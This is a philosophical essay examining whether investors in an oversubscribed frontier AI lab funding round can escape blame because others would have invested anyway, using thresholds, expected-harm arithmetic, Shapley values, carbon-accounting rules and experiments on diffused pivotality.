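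When we decide what to do, we already discount good deeds that someone else would do anyway. Parfit imagines that he can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and knows that if he saves the arm, someone else will certainly save the life. He should obviously save the arm. If a replaceable rescue counts for nothing in that decision, it is unclear why a replaceable harm should count for more.

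Parfit warned against thinking that an act must be harmless if nobody has a serious complaint about it. He thought this idea works well enough in a village, but a driver in a large city can delay a thousand people by two seconds each, causing a considerable total loss even though none of them has much to complain about. This warning doesn't rebut the defenders' point, because the driver adds to the total loss and a fully replaceable investor adds nothing.

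A better answer is that people can have a complaint without being worse off. If a stranger lets himself into your house while you are away, sleeps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it, you have lost nothing but can still object. The hired killer's victim has a much more serious complaint of the same kind, because the killer had no right to shoot, even if someone else was waiting to do it. If the lab violates people's rights by exposing them to grave danger without their consent, the nurse can object to anyone who knowingly funds that violation.

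Her complaint against the investor is still weaker than the victim's against the killer, because the killer was trying to kill and the investor only foresees a risk. Many philosophers who think it wrong to kill one person to save two will allow an act with harmful side effects if its benefits are large enough, and someone whose act adds no harm has less to justify. Christensen notes that many arms exporters would still have what they wanted if rebels destroyed the weapons soon after delivery, so their plans don't depend on anyone's suffering. The investor needs a little more than those exporters do, because the shares pay off only if the lab builds and sells powerful models. The investor therefore needs the lab to take the risk, but doesn't need it to end badly.

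### What the investor can still claim

An act-consequentialist should accept that the purchase was permissible if r was 1, the purchase influenced nobody else, and the investor had no better use for the money. People who condemn the replaceable killer already think that someone can act wrongly without making anything worse, so they have a reason to object to the investor too, though a weaker one. A good enough purpose might outweigh that reason, but profit alone seems too similar to the jellybeans to do so.

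The investor with the best defence against blame is one who checked that the round would fill anyway and would not have invested otherwise. Glover insisted on separating our judgement of acts from our judgement of people. He had in mind someone whose refusal we admire even though it was the wrong decision. By the same distinction, we may think less of an investor who expected a disaster and bought without hesitation, even if the purchase was permissible.

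Replaceability is a stronger defence for an investor who claims only to be *less* to blame than a sole backer who could have stopped the project. How much less depends on how far the act is wrong because of its effects. Being replaceable barely reduces the hired killer's blame, because murder is wrong chiefly for what the murderer does to the victim. Giving money to a company is usually innocent, and if it is wrong in this case, that is largely because of what the money may lead to. An investor whose money led to nothing extra can therefore claim to be substantially less to blame, though they still knowingly took part.

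If repair means compensating people for leaving them worse off, a fully replaceable investor owes none. But an investor who has profited from a wrong may have a duty to give up the gain, just as Jim should not keep the jellybeans. Christensen suggests that Britain could have given a sizeable share of its tear-gas proceeds to Hong Kong's democracy movement, mainly to show that it took the victims' interests seriously. An investor could likewise give a share of its profits to help the people the lab endangers.

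## What does the investment change in expectation?

An investor can rarely be certain that r is exactly 1. The replacement money might have fallen through, and if the lab's work endangers everyone, even a very small chance of having helped it may matter. Venkatesh mentions someone who fires a gun with only one loaded chamber at another person. The gun probably won't fire a bullet, but nobody would accept that as a defence. An act's expected difference is the sum of its possible effects, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people counts as much as one certain death.

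### Chickens by the crate

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) uses a threshold to answer a common defence of buying factory-farmed chicken, that one bird more or less makes no difference because no butcher reacts to a single sale. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, no single purchase makes a difference, since the butcher would have ordered two crates after 66 sales as well. But if they buy exactly 75, every purchase makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer after 74.

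If a customer knows nothing about the day's sales, there is a 1 in 25 chance that the total, including their purchase, is an exact multiple of 25. In that case, not buying would have spared 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, which is also the average effect per purchase. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a crate of 1,000 would make the chance 40 times smaller and the effect 40 times larger.

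The same reasoning can apply to a lab. Suppose the invented lab buys computing in blocks that cost $1 billion each and leaves any remaining money in the bank. An extra $100 million has a 1 in 10 chance of paying for another block, so it buys $100 million of computing on average, even though nine times out of ten it buys none.

The expected effect equals the average only if the customer has no idea how close the total is to a threshold and each new order is about as large as the sales that triggered it. Kagan accepted that the argument fails without the first condition. If you know that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, you know that your purchase won't add a crate.

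### Does every harm have a threshold?

Kagan thought that even pain must have thresholds. In his version of Parfit's torture case, a thousand people each control one switch on the same victim's machine, and each switch supposedly adds too little current for the victim to notice. If we ask the victim after each switch is flipped whether it hurts, the answer is "no" at the start and "yes" at the end. The answer must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a noticeable difference, and each person risks being the one who flips it.

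Julia Nefsky replied in the same year. She distinguished two versions of the argument, as Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch*. If the argument is about the pain itself, it resembles the ancient puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald but losing all of them does. Few people consider that a simple proof that one particular hair makes the difference. If the argument is about the victim's answers, these must change at some point, but a change in what someone says need not match a change in what they feel. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) also found problems with two variants of Kagan's argument, one of which assumes that if you can't tell A from B, or B from C, you can't tell A from C.

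Barnett argued, without relying on the victim's answers, that tiny contributions can matter. In his example, 10,000 thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops, which make a pint. The traveller at the bottom proposes to move to the top while everyone else moves down a step. She would gain almost a pint, and each of the others would lose one drop. If a drop never matters, the move reduces total suffering without making anyone worse off. But there is still one traveller on every step, so if they all feel thirst in the same way, total suffering can't have changed. A drop must therefore sometimes matter.

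Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson strengthened this argument in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, but also suggested a way for opponents to resist it. Hedden argued more directly in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that one pain can be slightly worse than another even if the sufferer can't tell them apart, much as two objects can differ in temperature by less than a thermometer can detect.

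An investor in a frontier lab gains little from this dispute. Unlike thirst, being killed by an AI system does not come in degrees, and its probability can rise by a millionth without anyone feeling the change. The investor could more plausibly object that the lab is nowhere near a threshold.

### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, illustrates the objection with an imaginary T-shirt seller called Richard. Each month Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them for heat. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, 5,000 more than usual. For one purchase to add one T-shirt in expectation, the chance that sales came to exactly 18,001 would have to be 1 in 5,000. Given Richard's past sales, the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect of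 a purchase is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of such buffers. Shops sell meat that has passed its date to dog-food makers, for example, so a small drop in a butcher's sales may never affect the farm. The buffers don't have to be large if they are reliable. Even when a purchase affects the price of cattle, ranchers may respond very little, because they tend to raise as many animals as they can afford.

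Hedden answered that buffers move thresholds without removing them. We know that Budolfson's T-shirt buyer is far from the threshold only because the example gives both the threshold and the sales record. In the worldwide chicken trade, even experts don't know where the thresholds are. Ranchers' earnings this year also affect how much they can invest next year, so a purchase can have effects long after the buffer seems to have absorbed it. And a purchase can do more harm than good in expectation even if its expected effect is smaller than the average effect. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred people who each eat a chicken, this is true of a purchase that adds only a hundredth of a chicken in expectation.

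Hedden conceded that our ignorance would not save Kagan's argument if somebody had designed the supply chain to keep demand away from the thresholds. He saw little reason to suspect this of the meat trade, but the concession matters a great deal for share sales.

### Is a waiting list a buffer?

Bankers price share sales so that orders will exceed supply. An investor who reads that orders are seven times the number of shares on offer is in much the same position as Kagan's customer after the phone call. The unfilled orders are therefore a buffer, and probably a more reliable one than any in the meat trade.

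In the invented round, 599 other investors have placed orders. One refusal costs the lab $100 million only if fewer than 100 of them would have paid, so at least 500 would have had to drop out. If each decided by tossing a coin, the chance of this would be far below one in a trillion trillion. But investors don't decide independently. A market crash or a scandal at the lab could make most of them withdraw together, and nearly all of the chance comes from events like these. An investor who would have withdrawn too can ignore those events, because the lab would not have received that investor's money either.

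In one respect, the waiting list is a weaker defence for investors than Richard's surplus is for his customers. A T-shirt buyer makes a difference only if sales reach one exact number, but an investor who stays when the others leave makes a difference whenever the round falls short, whether by one investor or ninety.

A large order book can also lead the banks to sell more shares, which is the kind of threshold Kagan describes. If the nearly $500 billion of orders for Anthropic's shares caused all of the sale's $17 billion growth, each dollar ordered added an average of 3.4 cents to the sale, and a $100 million order added $3.4 million in expectation. That is probably too high, because bankers looking at $500 billion of padded orders would hardly notice another $100 million.

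In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell suggested testing whether a buffer excuses people by comparing the number who would have to change their behaviour to get past it with the number who would do so if morality required it. In the invented round, 501 of the 600 investors would have to refuse before the lab lost any money. If only 50 of them would refuse on moral grounds, those 50 can't affect the lab even by acting together, and Chappell sees nothing paradoxical in a moral theory on which they shouldn't bother. If 550 might refuse, no investor can be confident that the waiting list will cover all the refusals.

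Budolfson pointed out an awkward consequence of judging purchases by their expected effects. Farmers could make it harmless for any one customer to buy meat by deliberately raising and wasting even more animals, so crueller farming would make buying meat easier to justify. A lab could similarly make any one investment harmless by hiring bankers to find another 500 bidders. People who find this absurd probably believe that taking part can be wrong whatever its effects, as it is for the hired killer.

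### Eighty expected deaths

Let h be the expected harm from each additional dollar the lab receives. The expected harm from an investment of I dollars is then

E = (1 − r) × I × h

This leaves out any money that the investor's name attracts. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra $10 billion adds 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, to the chance that the lab's work kills all 8 billion people. That is 800,000 expected deaths, or 80 for every extra $1 million.

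If r is 0.99, the investor's $100 million gives the lab $1 million it would not otherwise have had, and E is 80 deaths. That is an average, since the investment will almost certainly kill nobody but adds a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone. If r is 0.9999, the lab gains only $10,000, and E is 0.8 deaths.

The table shows the expected deaths from the same $100 million for other values of r and h. A minus sign means the investment saves lives in expectation.

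| Change in the chance of extinction from an extra $10 billion | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 | r = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 percentage points | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 8 |
| +0.01 percentage points | 8,000 | 800 | 80 | 0.8 |
| +0.0001 percentage points | 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| −0.01 percentage points | −8,000 | −800 | −80 | −0.8 |

The expected harm is large even though others would have replaced almost all of the investment. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, 80 expected deaths are a cost of $800 million, eight times the investment. At r = 0.9999 the cost falls to $8 million, which is less than many investors would hope to earn on $100 million in a year. So an investor who is "almost certainly replaceable" could be doing far more harm than any profit could justify, or only a fairly modest amount.

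The formula also sets a very strict standard for small investors. A nurse who buys $10,000 of new shares at r = 0.99 adds 0.008 expected deaths, a loss again valued at eight times her investment. Nefsky makes a similar complaint about driving in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Her Ms Lavish drives a large car for fun on most Sundays, while Ms Green hardly ever drives but occasionally goes to the woods to hike. If a trip by each produces the same emissions and gives the same pleasure, then judged by expected harm, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds it implausible that Ms Green is doing anything wrong.

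### Where could a value of h come from?

The illustrative figure is not absurdly high for someone who takes the danger seriously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and the industry spends $10 trillion in that time. On average, each $10 billion then accounts for 0.01 percentage points of the risk. But the average is a poor guide to the effect of the next dollar. If the lab is waiting for chips and already has more cash than it can spend, another $1 million may do nothing for a year or two. If it is about to cancel a training run for lack of money, as a lab with an unfilled funding round might be, the next $1 million could have a much larger effect than average.

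The lab's cash reserve is another buffer. Hedden's reply to Budolfson applies to it too, because money the lab doesn't spend this year can buy chips next year.

Without the $100 million, the lab might also just train the same model slightly later. Nefsky describes a similar argument of Budolfson's, that if one driver stays at home, the world will reach the same level of emissions a fraction of a second later. But even a short delay is valuable when the danger is to everyone. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, postponing that danger by one minute gives 8 billion people an extra six seconds each in expectation, or about 1,500 years of life in total. The same minute's delay to a new medicine would cause deaths, so it isn't obvious that slowing the lab is good overall.

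The formula also has to count money that reaches other labs. Suppose the investor takes a place in Anthropic's round, and the displaced buyer puts a tenth of the money into an OpenAI round that would otherwise have gone unfilled. Anthropic gains $1 million from the original investment, and OpenAI gains about $10 million. If a dollar adds the same expected harm at either lab, most of the expected harm comes through OpenAI, even though the investor put no money there.

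### Can anyone estimate such small chances?

The expected harm is 100 times greater if r = 0.99 than if r = 0.9999, but nobody can tell the two apart by looking at an order book. Suppose that r falls short of 1 only because the other orders might collapse, and that an analyst has watched 300 similar sales without seeing this happen. If the true rate of collapse were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collapses in 300 sales. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the analyst would need to watch about 30,000 sales without a collapse. Frontier labs have held far fewer sales than that, so an investor who claims to know r to four decimal places is guessing.

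Estimating h is even harder, because there is no record of AI catastrophes. Nefsky notes that some writers doubt whether anyone can put a number on the expected harm of a single drive, and climate scientists have far better data than anyone has on AI.

If we ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in a million, the answer depends on how we divide up the investment. The investor's 1 in 100 million would count for nothing. But a fund that bought $100 billion of shares at the same values of r and h would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, which is above the limit. If it bought the same shares in a thousand separate orders, each would fall below the limit and the fund could ignore them all.

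Rough estimates can still rule out some positions. An investor who accepts the illustrative value of h and thinks one expected death is too many must believe r is above 0.9998. Someone who is only "fairly sure" that others would have paid is much less confident than that.

### When the sign is unknown

The lab may also do good. Suppose the extra $10 billion, besides adding to the risk, led to medicines that saved a million lives. That would be 100 lives saved for every $1 million, against 80 expected deaths, so at r = 0.99 the investment would save a net 20 lives in expectation. If we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, the benefits would have to be far larger to outweigh the risk.

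The lab might also take business from a more dangerous one. Suppose a rival loses $500,000 for every $1 million this lab gains, and each dollar causes three times as much expected harm at the rival. The extra $1 million then causes 80 expected deaths through this lab and prevents 120 through the rival, a net reduction of 40. If each dollar is equally harmful at both labs, the same $1 million causes a net increase of 40 expected deaths. Replaceability reduces the good in the same proportion as the harm, so an investor who wants to help the safer lab also gives it only $1 million that it would not otherwise have had.

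Tallinn has acknowledged that he is unsure whether the safety work he supported at Anthropic makes up for the AI development he also supported. Many investors are in that position, and some will be tempted to treat their uncertainty as part of the replaceability defence. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell describes the same move among friends who say that one vote makes no difference. When challenged, they start arguing that nobody can tell which candidate is better, apparently without realising that they have changed the subject. Uncertainty about whether a lab does more good than harm is as good an excuse for a sole backer as for the hundredth investor in an oversubscribed round, so it doesn't depend on whether someone else would have invested.

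Nearly every act has distant effects that nobody can foresee, a problem that Hedden associates with the philosopher James Lenman. We can often reasonably ignore these effects. A drive to the shops might disturb the atmosphere and so change where a storm hits next year, but, as Nefsky points out, it is as likely to make the storm less harmful as more harmful, so these chances cancel out. With a frontier lab, however, we have specific reasons to expect harm and specific reasons to expect good, and no reason to think they are equally strong.

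An investor can still weigh these possibilities. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that an extra $10 billion adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk, and 40% likely that it reduces the risk by the same amount, should expect 16 deaths from the investment at r = 0.99. If the percentages are reversed, they should expect it to save 16 lives. When a small change of opinion reverses the answer, it makes sense to look for better evidence before buying, especially about what this lab would do with more money, and to compare the shares with other uses of the $100 million whose effects are clearer. People who think killing someone is worse than failing to save them won't let 80 possible deaths cancel out 80 possible rescues.

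The closer r is to 1, the less it matters if an investor is wrong about the sign of the investment's effect. With the illustrative figures, if an investor in the invented round believes that r is 0.9999, theவestment would either cause 0.8 expected deaths or save 0.8 expected lives, depending on the sign. At r = 0, which is possible in a round like OpenAI's in late 2026, an investor hoping to save 8,000 lives could instead cause 8,000 expected deaths.

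## Does each investor answer for a share of the whole?

At r = 0.99, each of the hundred investors in the invented round adds 80 expected deaths, so their individual effects sum to 8,000. But their $10 billion as a whole adds 800,000. If investors answer only for what they individually change, none of them answers for the other 792,000. A natural reply is that we should divide a joint harm among the people who contributed to it, whatever each one changed. Parfit called this the share-of-the-total view.

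### Three divisions of 800,000 deaths

The simplest method is to divide the harm among investors in proportion to the money each supplied. The investor supplied 1% of the round and so answers for 8,000 expected deaths, a hundred times the marginal figure. The replacement rate doesn't enter the calculation, so the 500 rejected orders don't reduce the investor's share.

A more elaborate method uses the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time in a random order, and note how much each adds to the result on arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of these additions over every possible order:

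Shapley value of i = average of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

P is the set of people who arrived before i, and v is the harm (or good) that a set of people would produce without the rest.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who each give $1,000 to a charity and together produce 15 units of good. Neither gift achieves anything without the other, so each donor can truthfully claim to have made a difference of 15, and their claims add up to 30. The Shapley method credits all 15 units to whichever donor arrives second, then averages across the two possible orders, so each donor gets 7.5. EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains that the values always add up to the total and that people who contribute the same amount get the same credit.

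Those two properties are enough to determine the share of each of the 100 investors who paid. They contributed equally, so each is assigned 8,000 expected deaths, the same number as when the deaths are divided by share of the round.

The answer changes if we include all 600 investors who were willing to pay. In a random order, the investor is among the first 100 one time in six and adds 8,000 expected deaths. The other five times the round is already full and the investor adds nothing. The average is about 1,333. (If the lab could do nothing dangerous without the full $10 billion, the hundredth arrival would add all 800,000, and each investor would be hundredth one time in 600. The average is again 1,333.)

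This division assigns five-sixths of the harm to the 500 people whom the lab turned away, though none of their money reached it. They may deserve criticism for trying to invest, but it is odd to make them answer for what the lab did with other people's money. The calculation treats those who paid and those who were willing to pay as equals because it measures what each person could have added, which is the same for both groups.

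The lab also contributes, since investors' money does no harm without a lab to spend it. If we count the lab and assume that the danger grows in proportion to the money, responsibility for most of the harm shifts to the lab.

| Who is counted | Each investor's expected deaths | Deaths assigned to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 who paid | 8,000 | Not counted |
| The 100 who paid, and the lab | 4,000 | 400,000 |
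| All 600 willing investors | 1,333 | Not counted |
| All 600 willing investors, and the lab | 112 | About 733,000 |

In the last row, an investor adds something only if it arrives after the lab and before the round is full, which rarely happens. The result is close to the marginal figure of 80, although the method was meant to be an alternative to marginal thinking.

So we can't use the Shapley value to decide whether replaceability matters. We have already decided that when we choose whether to count only the people who paid, which ignores the replacements, or all 600, which gives the investor a large discount for them. If half the rejected orders turned out to be padding, each genuine investor's share would rise from 1,333 to 2,286.

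### The trapped miners

Parfit rejected the share-of-the-total view because it can lead people to make terrible choices. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft with rising floodwater. Four people standing on a platform would be just heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. Four volunteers are ready, and a fifth person could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere by herself. If she joins, her share of the rescue is a fifth of a hundred, or twenty lives. That is more than ten, so on this view, she should join. But the four volunteers would have saved the miners without her, so her joining saves no one and leaves the ten others to die.

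We can repair the view for this case by subtracting from her share whatever she takes from the other rescuers' shares. Her joining reduces each of the other four shares from twenty-five miners to twenty. The total reduction is twenty, which cancels out her own share.

The repaired view fails in a second case. Now only four people can reach the platform, so all of them are needed, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners is twenty-five, so the view implies that she should save the fifty, and the miners die. To get the right answer, we would also have to credit her with the seventy-five lives that her presence allows the others to save. But then each of the four gets credit for all hundred miners, and the credit is no longer divided into shares. Parfit concluded that we should compare what would happen if we did something with what would happen if we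 didn't.

Four people can each save the same hundred lives. This is a familiar result, though it may seem wrong. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges in the majority each made the difference between winning and losing, though there was only one victory.

The Shapley value also fails Parfit's tests. It credits each of five rescuers with saving twenty lives and each of four rescuers with saving twenty-five, so anyone who tried to maximize their own Shapley value would choose wrongly in both cases.

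An investor could make the same mistake. Suppose the investor can either refuse the shares, which prevents 80 expected deaths, or spend the same effort on something that prevents 500. If the investor counts deaths in proportion to their share of the round, refusing seems to prevent 8,000. The investor therefore refuses, and 420 more people die in expectation than if they had chosen the alternative.

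This is a decisive objection to using shares to decide what to do, but not to using them afterwards to judge what people did. The rescuers were asking where they could do the most good, while a judge asks how far someone took part in a wrong. Parfit himself said that if five people stand on the platform, they save the miners together, even though none of them individually makes a difference. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that another philosopher, Eggleston, complains that Parfit's principle about acts that together do harm commits him to saying that mere participation can matter, which is inconsistent with his reasons for rejecting shares. The complaint has some force, because if taking part can make an act wrong, it is reasonable to ask how large a part someone took.

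Shares are still a poor measure of blame, because blame has no fixed total. In Parfit's example of two gunmen, the second doesn't halve the guilt of the first. Contributing less money can count in an investor's favour, as can what the investor knew and intended. But it doesn't follow that an investor who supplied 1% of the money deserves 1% of the blame, or that bringing in more investors would leave less blame for the others.

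### Doing one's part when others don't

Shares make more sense when a group has a job to do or a bill to pay. Suppose the 100 investors together ought to spend $1 billion, or $10 million each, on reducing the danger, and 60 refuse. The other 40 could pay $10 million each and leave more than half the work undone, or pay $25 million each and finish it.

Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, argued that a duty to do good should not become more demanding when other people neglect it. He proposed that people should do as much good as they can, but need not give up more than they would if everybody did their part, so the 40 would owe $10 million each. He later wrote that the real problem with utilitarianism, which sets no such limit, is that it is unfair to people who comply with it when others don't.

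*Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) replies that the people in need shouldn't have to suffer for others' failings either, and that their suffering is far worse than paying a little extra. The reply is persuasive when the shortfall could lead to deaths. Moreover, Murphy's limit applies to duties of beneficence, such as a bystander's duty to help. The 40 investors funded some of the danger, so they have less reason than bystanders to complain about an extra $15 million.

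Even if Murphy is right, his principle doesn't support the replaceability defence. It keeps other people's bad behaviour from increasing what an investor owes, but doesn't make that behaviour an excuse. If everyone complied, the investor would have to give up the profit on the shares. When 500 others are eager to buy, refusing may no longer be the most useful way to make that sacrifice, but the investor should still be willing to make one of the same size.

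### Profiting from other people's restraint

Investors who stay out on principle may have a fairness complaint against those who invest. Wei Dai gave up a 350-fold gain by refusing to back Anthropic, while people who shared his fears and invested anyway became rich. *The problem of collective impact* describes a family of theories associated with the philosopher Garrett Cullity. On these theories, a group can have a collective obligation to prevent a harm, and it is unfair for some members not to do their part while others do.

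The standard comparison is with a passenger who sneaks onto the subway without paying the $3 fare. The lost $3 won't affect the service, but the passenger can ride only because other people pay. An investor can similarly benefit from other people's refusal to invest. In an oversubscribed round, each investor who withdraws on principle leaves a place for someone else. A large boycott can also raise the remaining buyers' returns, as it may have done for tobacco shares.

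In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky doubts that fairness can give anyone a reason to join in unless joining in could help bring about the result. If villagers pile sandbags against a river that is certain to flood them anyway, a neighbour who stays at home isn't exploiting their work. Similarly, if refusing to fund a lab could never help to slow it, an investor who funds it isn't shirking a useful task. Parfit made the related point that people may object to free-riding only when they think they are profiting at others' expense, and someone whose contribution would have done nothing leaves nobody worse off by withholding it.

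Dai would have given up the gain whether or not anyone else invested, so other investors didn't cost him anything. His complaint is therefore weaker than a fare-paying passenger's. He could still reasonably object if someone who agreed that the money was tainted took the place he had refused and kept all the profit. That investor could meet the objection by giving the profit away.

### How banks count their share of emissions

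Banks and investment funds already divide a joint harm by shares. The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), which a group of Dutch financial institutions founded in 2015, publishes rules for working out how much of a company's greenhouse gas emissions each of its investors and lenders should report. More than 670 institutions had joined by November 2025. PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025) uses this formula for a listed company:

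financed emissions = (value of the holding ÷ value of the company) × the company's emissions

The value of the company is the market value of all its shares, plus its debts as recorded in its accounts and any minority shareholders' interests in its subsidiaries. Suppose the invented lab is listed, has shares worth $1 trillion and debts of $250 billion, and emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. An investor with $100 million of its shares holds 0.008% of the $1.25 trillion total, and so reports 0.008% of the emissions, or 800 tonnes.

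Analysts often subtract a company's cash from its value, but PCAF doesn't, because investors' shares of the emissions would then add up to more than 100%. If a company has $50 million of equity, $50 million of debt and $20 million of cash, subtracting the cash leaves $80 million. The shareholders together would report 63% of the emissions, and so would the lenders.

The formula doesn't depend on whether anyone would have replaced the investor or whether the shares were new. Someone who bought shares from another investor reports as much as someone who paid the lab for an equal holding. The share is calculated from the whole company's funding, not one funding round. If we applied the rule to the 800,000 expected deaths, the investor would report 64 of them, not 8,000, and the lab's earlier backers and its lenders would report nearly all the rest.

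Some of the results are strange. If the lab's share price doubled, someone who had lent it $100 million would report 0.0044% of its emissions instead of 0.008%, though neither the loan nor the emissions had changed. For private companies, PCAF uses the equity in the accounts instead of a market price. If past losses have made that figure negative, as often happens at start-ups, the lenders report all the emissions and the shareholders report none. Institutions also count only what they hold on one fixed date, such as the last day of their financial year, so a fund that bought and sold a lab's shares between two such dates would report nothing.

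The rules largely prevent two shareholders from counting the same tonne, but they can't prevent double counting along a supply chain. A chip factory's own emissions are also part of the supply-chain emissions of the lab that buys the chips, and a fund that owns shares in both companies counts them twice. PCAF accepts this as unavoidable and requires institutions to report supply-chain emissions separately, so readers can see where the overlap may be. Frontier AI would have the same problem on a larger scale, because Nvidia sells chips to the labs and also owns shares in them.

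### What is a share good for?

Disclosure is the easiest use, because a published number can be informative without implying that anyone is to blame. IFRS S2, an international standard for climate reporting, requires disclosure of financed emissions, according to EY's *PCAF updates its Financed emissions and Insurance-associated emissions standards* (2025). But the risk that a lab imposes has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. PCAF grades the data behind each figure from 1, for emissions that an outside auditor has checked, to 5, for estimates from industry averages. Any estimate of the expected deaths from a lab's work would be far less reliable than a 5. For now, an investor could usefully disclose how much of each lab it owns and how much new money it has supplied, and leave readers to judge the danger themselves.

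Dividing compensation into shares makes more sense than dividing blame, because the victims' losses have a total that somebody has to pay. If a lab caused $50 billion of damage without killing everyone, the investor would owe $500 million by share of the round but only $5 million by share of the company's equity. Share of the round is the fairer basis if the damage came from a model that the round paid for, and share of the company is fairer if it came from the lab's general work. The law normally protects shareholders from owing more than they invested, so any such payment would be voluntary.

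Someone who joins a shared project may also owe something for damage that another member did. Nefsky discusses an example by the philosopher Christopher Kutz in which two people go for a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks. The second person did nothing wrong, but the picnic was theirs too, so they may owe the gardener an apology or some of the cost. An investor who knowingly paid for the lab's plans is more closely involved in them than a saver whose index fund holds the shares, and so has more reason to help pay for any damage.

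Giving up profits doesn't require dividing the harm among investors, because each investor's gain is already separate. If $100 million of Anthropic's shares gained $46 million, and the same money in a harmless investment would have earned $2 million, the investor made an extra $44 million by choosing Anthropic. The investor can calculate that figure without knowing r, how large the danger is, or how many other people were waiting to buy.

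## What if every investor reasons this way?

An investor who says "someone else would have funded it" is predicting what other people will do, and some of those people may be relying on the same argument. In the hypothetical round, 500 more investors are waiting to buy. Some of them see no danger in the lab's work. Others may be as worried as the investor and have ordered shares only because the round looked certain to fill. If so, each worried investor is replaceable partly because the others accept the argument too.

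### A game with two outcomes

Suppose all 600 investors in the invented case want the same things. Each expects a profit of $20 million on $100 million of shares. Each would give up as much as $30 million to keep $100 million away from the lab, but would give up nothing if the lab will raise the money anyway. The table shows the choice one of them faces.

| Orders from the other 599 | Lab's money if this investor refuses | Lab's money if this investor orders | Better choice |
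|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0.1 billion | Refuse |
| 99 | $9.9 billion | $10 billion | Refuse |
| 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion | Order |
| 599 | $10 billion | $10 billion | Order |

This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. In the first, everyone orders, and an investor who withdraws loses a chance of profit without reducing the lab's funding. In the second, nobody orders, and nobody wants to go first. All 600 would prefer the second outcome, but if they start in the first, no single investor can move them to it. Each can truthfully say that the lab would have had the money anyway, although it would have had nothing if they had all refused.

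Real investors disagree about the danger. If 60 of the 600 don't care about it, they will order whatever the others do. The other 540 can still refuse, because each sees only 60 orders, too few to fill the round, and the lab then raises $6 billion instead of $10 billion. But if 100 don't care, they fill the round alone, and the other 500 may as well buy. So the defence is self-fulfilling only when the investors without scruples are too few to fund the lab themselves. Nobody knows how Anthropic's buyers divided in November 2026, though most had probably never considered refusing.

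### Mice, vaccines and cheap flights

Economists have tested how people behave in such situations, with real money and real harm. In the best-known experiment, published in 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a healthy mouse be gassed, and 46% accepted. Other participants bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. Over ten rounds, 72% of the sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

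Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that traders in the mouse market had ten chances to let the mouse die for money, while people deciding alone had only one. In their own version, 404 people could take money if they gave up a donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient. Of those who decided alone and once, 41% would do so for 10 Swiss francs or less, compared with 75% of those who traded for ten rounds. But the figure was 42% for people who traded only once and 69% for people who decided alone ten times, so repetition explained nearly all of the difference. The mouse market was a poor test of the replaceability defence anyway, because either member of a pair could save the mouse by refusing to trade.

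Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, came closer to the investor's situation. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each person could take €10 or nothing, and if even one of them took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups 59% took it, against 46% of the people who decided alone about one mouse. Every mouse in every group died. (The mice were surplus laboratory stock that would otherwise all have died, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

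People who thought their own choice was likely to be pivotal took the money much less often. In the model that Falk and colleagues use, someone who cares only about consequences takes the €10 if

moral cost ≤ €10 ÷ probability of being pivotal

A person who would want €50 to cause the deaths alone will therefore do it for €10 once the chance of being pivotal falls to one in five. Each person who accepts makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal will save the mice, so people with slightly stronger scruples accept too. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant would have needed about €71 to accept the death of eight mice, yet all eight died in every group and nobody received more than €10.

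A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 40% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation, 58% kept the money. When the groups chose again, knowing how the first round had ended, that figure rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed.

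In some groups, people chose one at a time and could see what those before them had done. About a third took the money while the donation was still intact, compared with about 95% after someone had destroyed it. An investor who reads that a share sale is six times oversubscribed is in nearly the same position as those who knew the donation was lost, except that other investors can still withdraw their orders.

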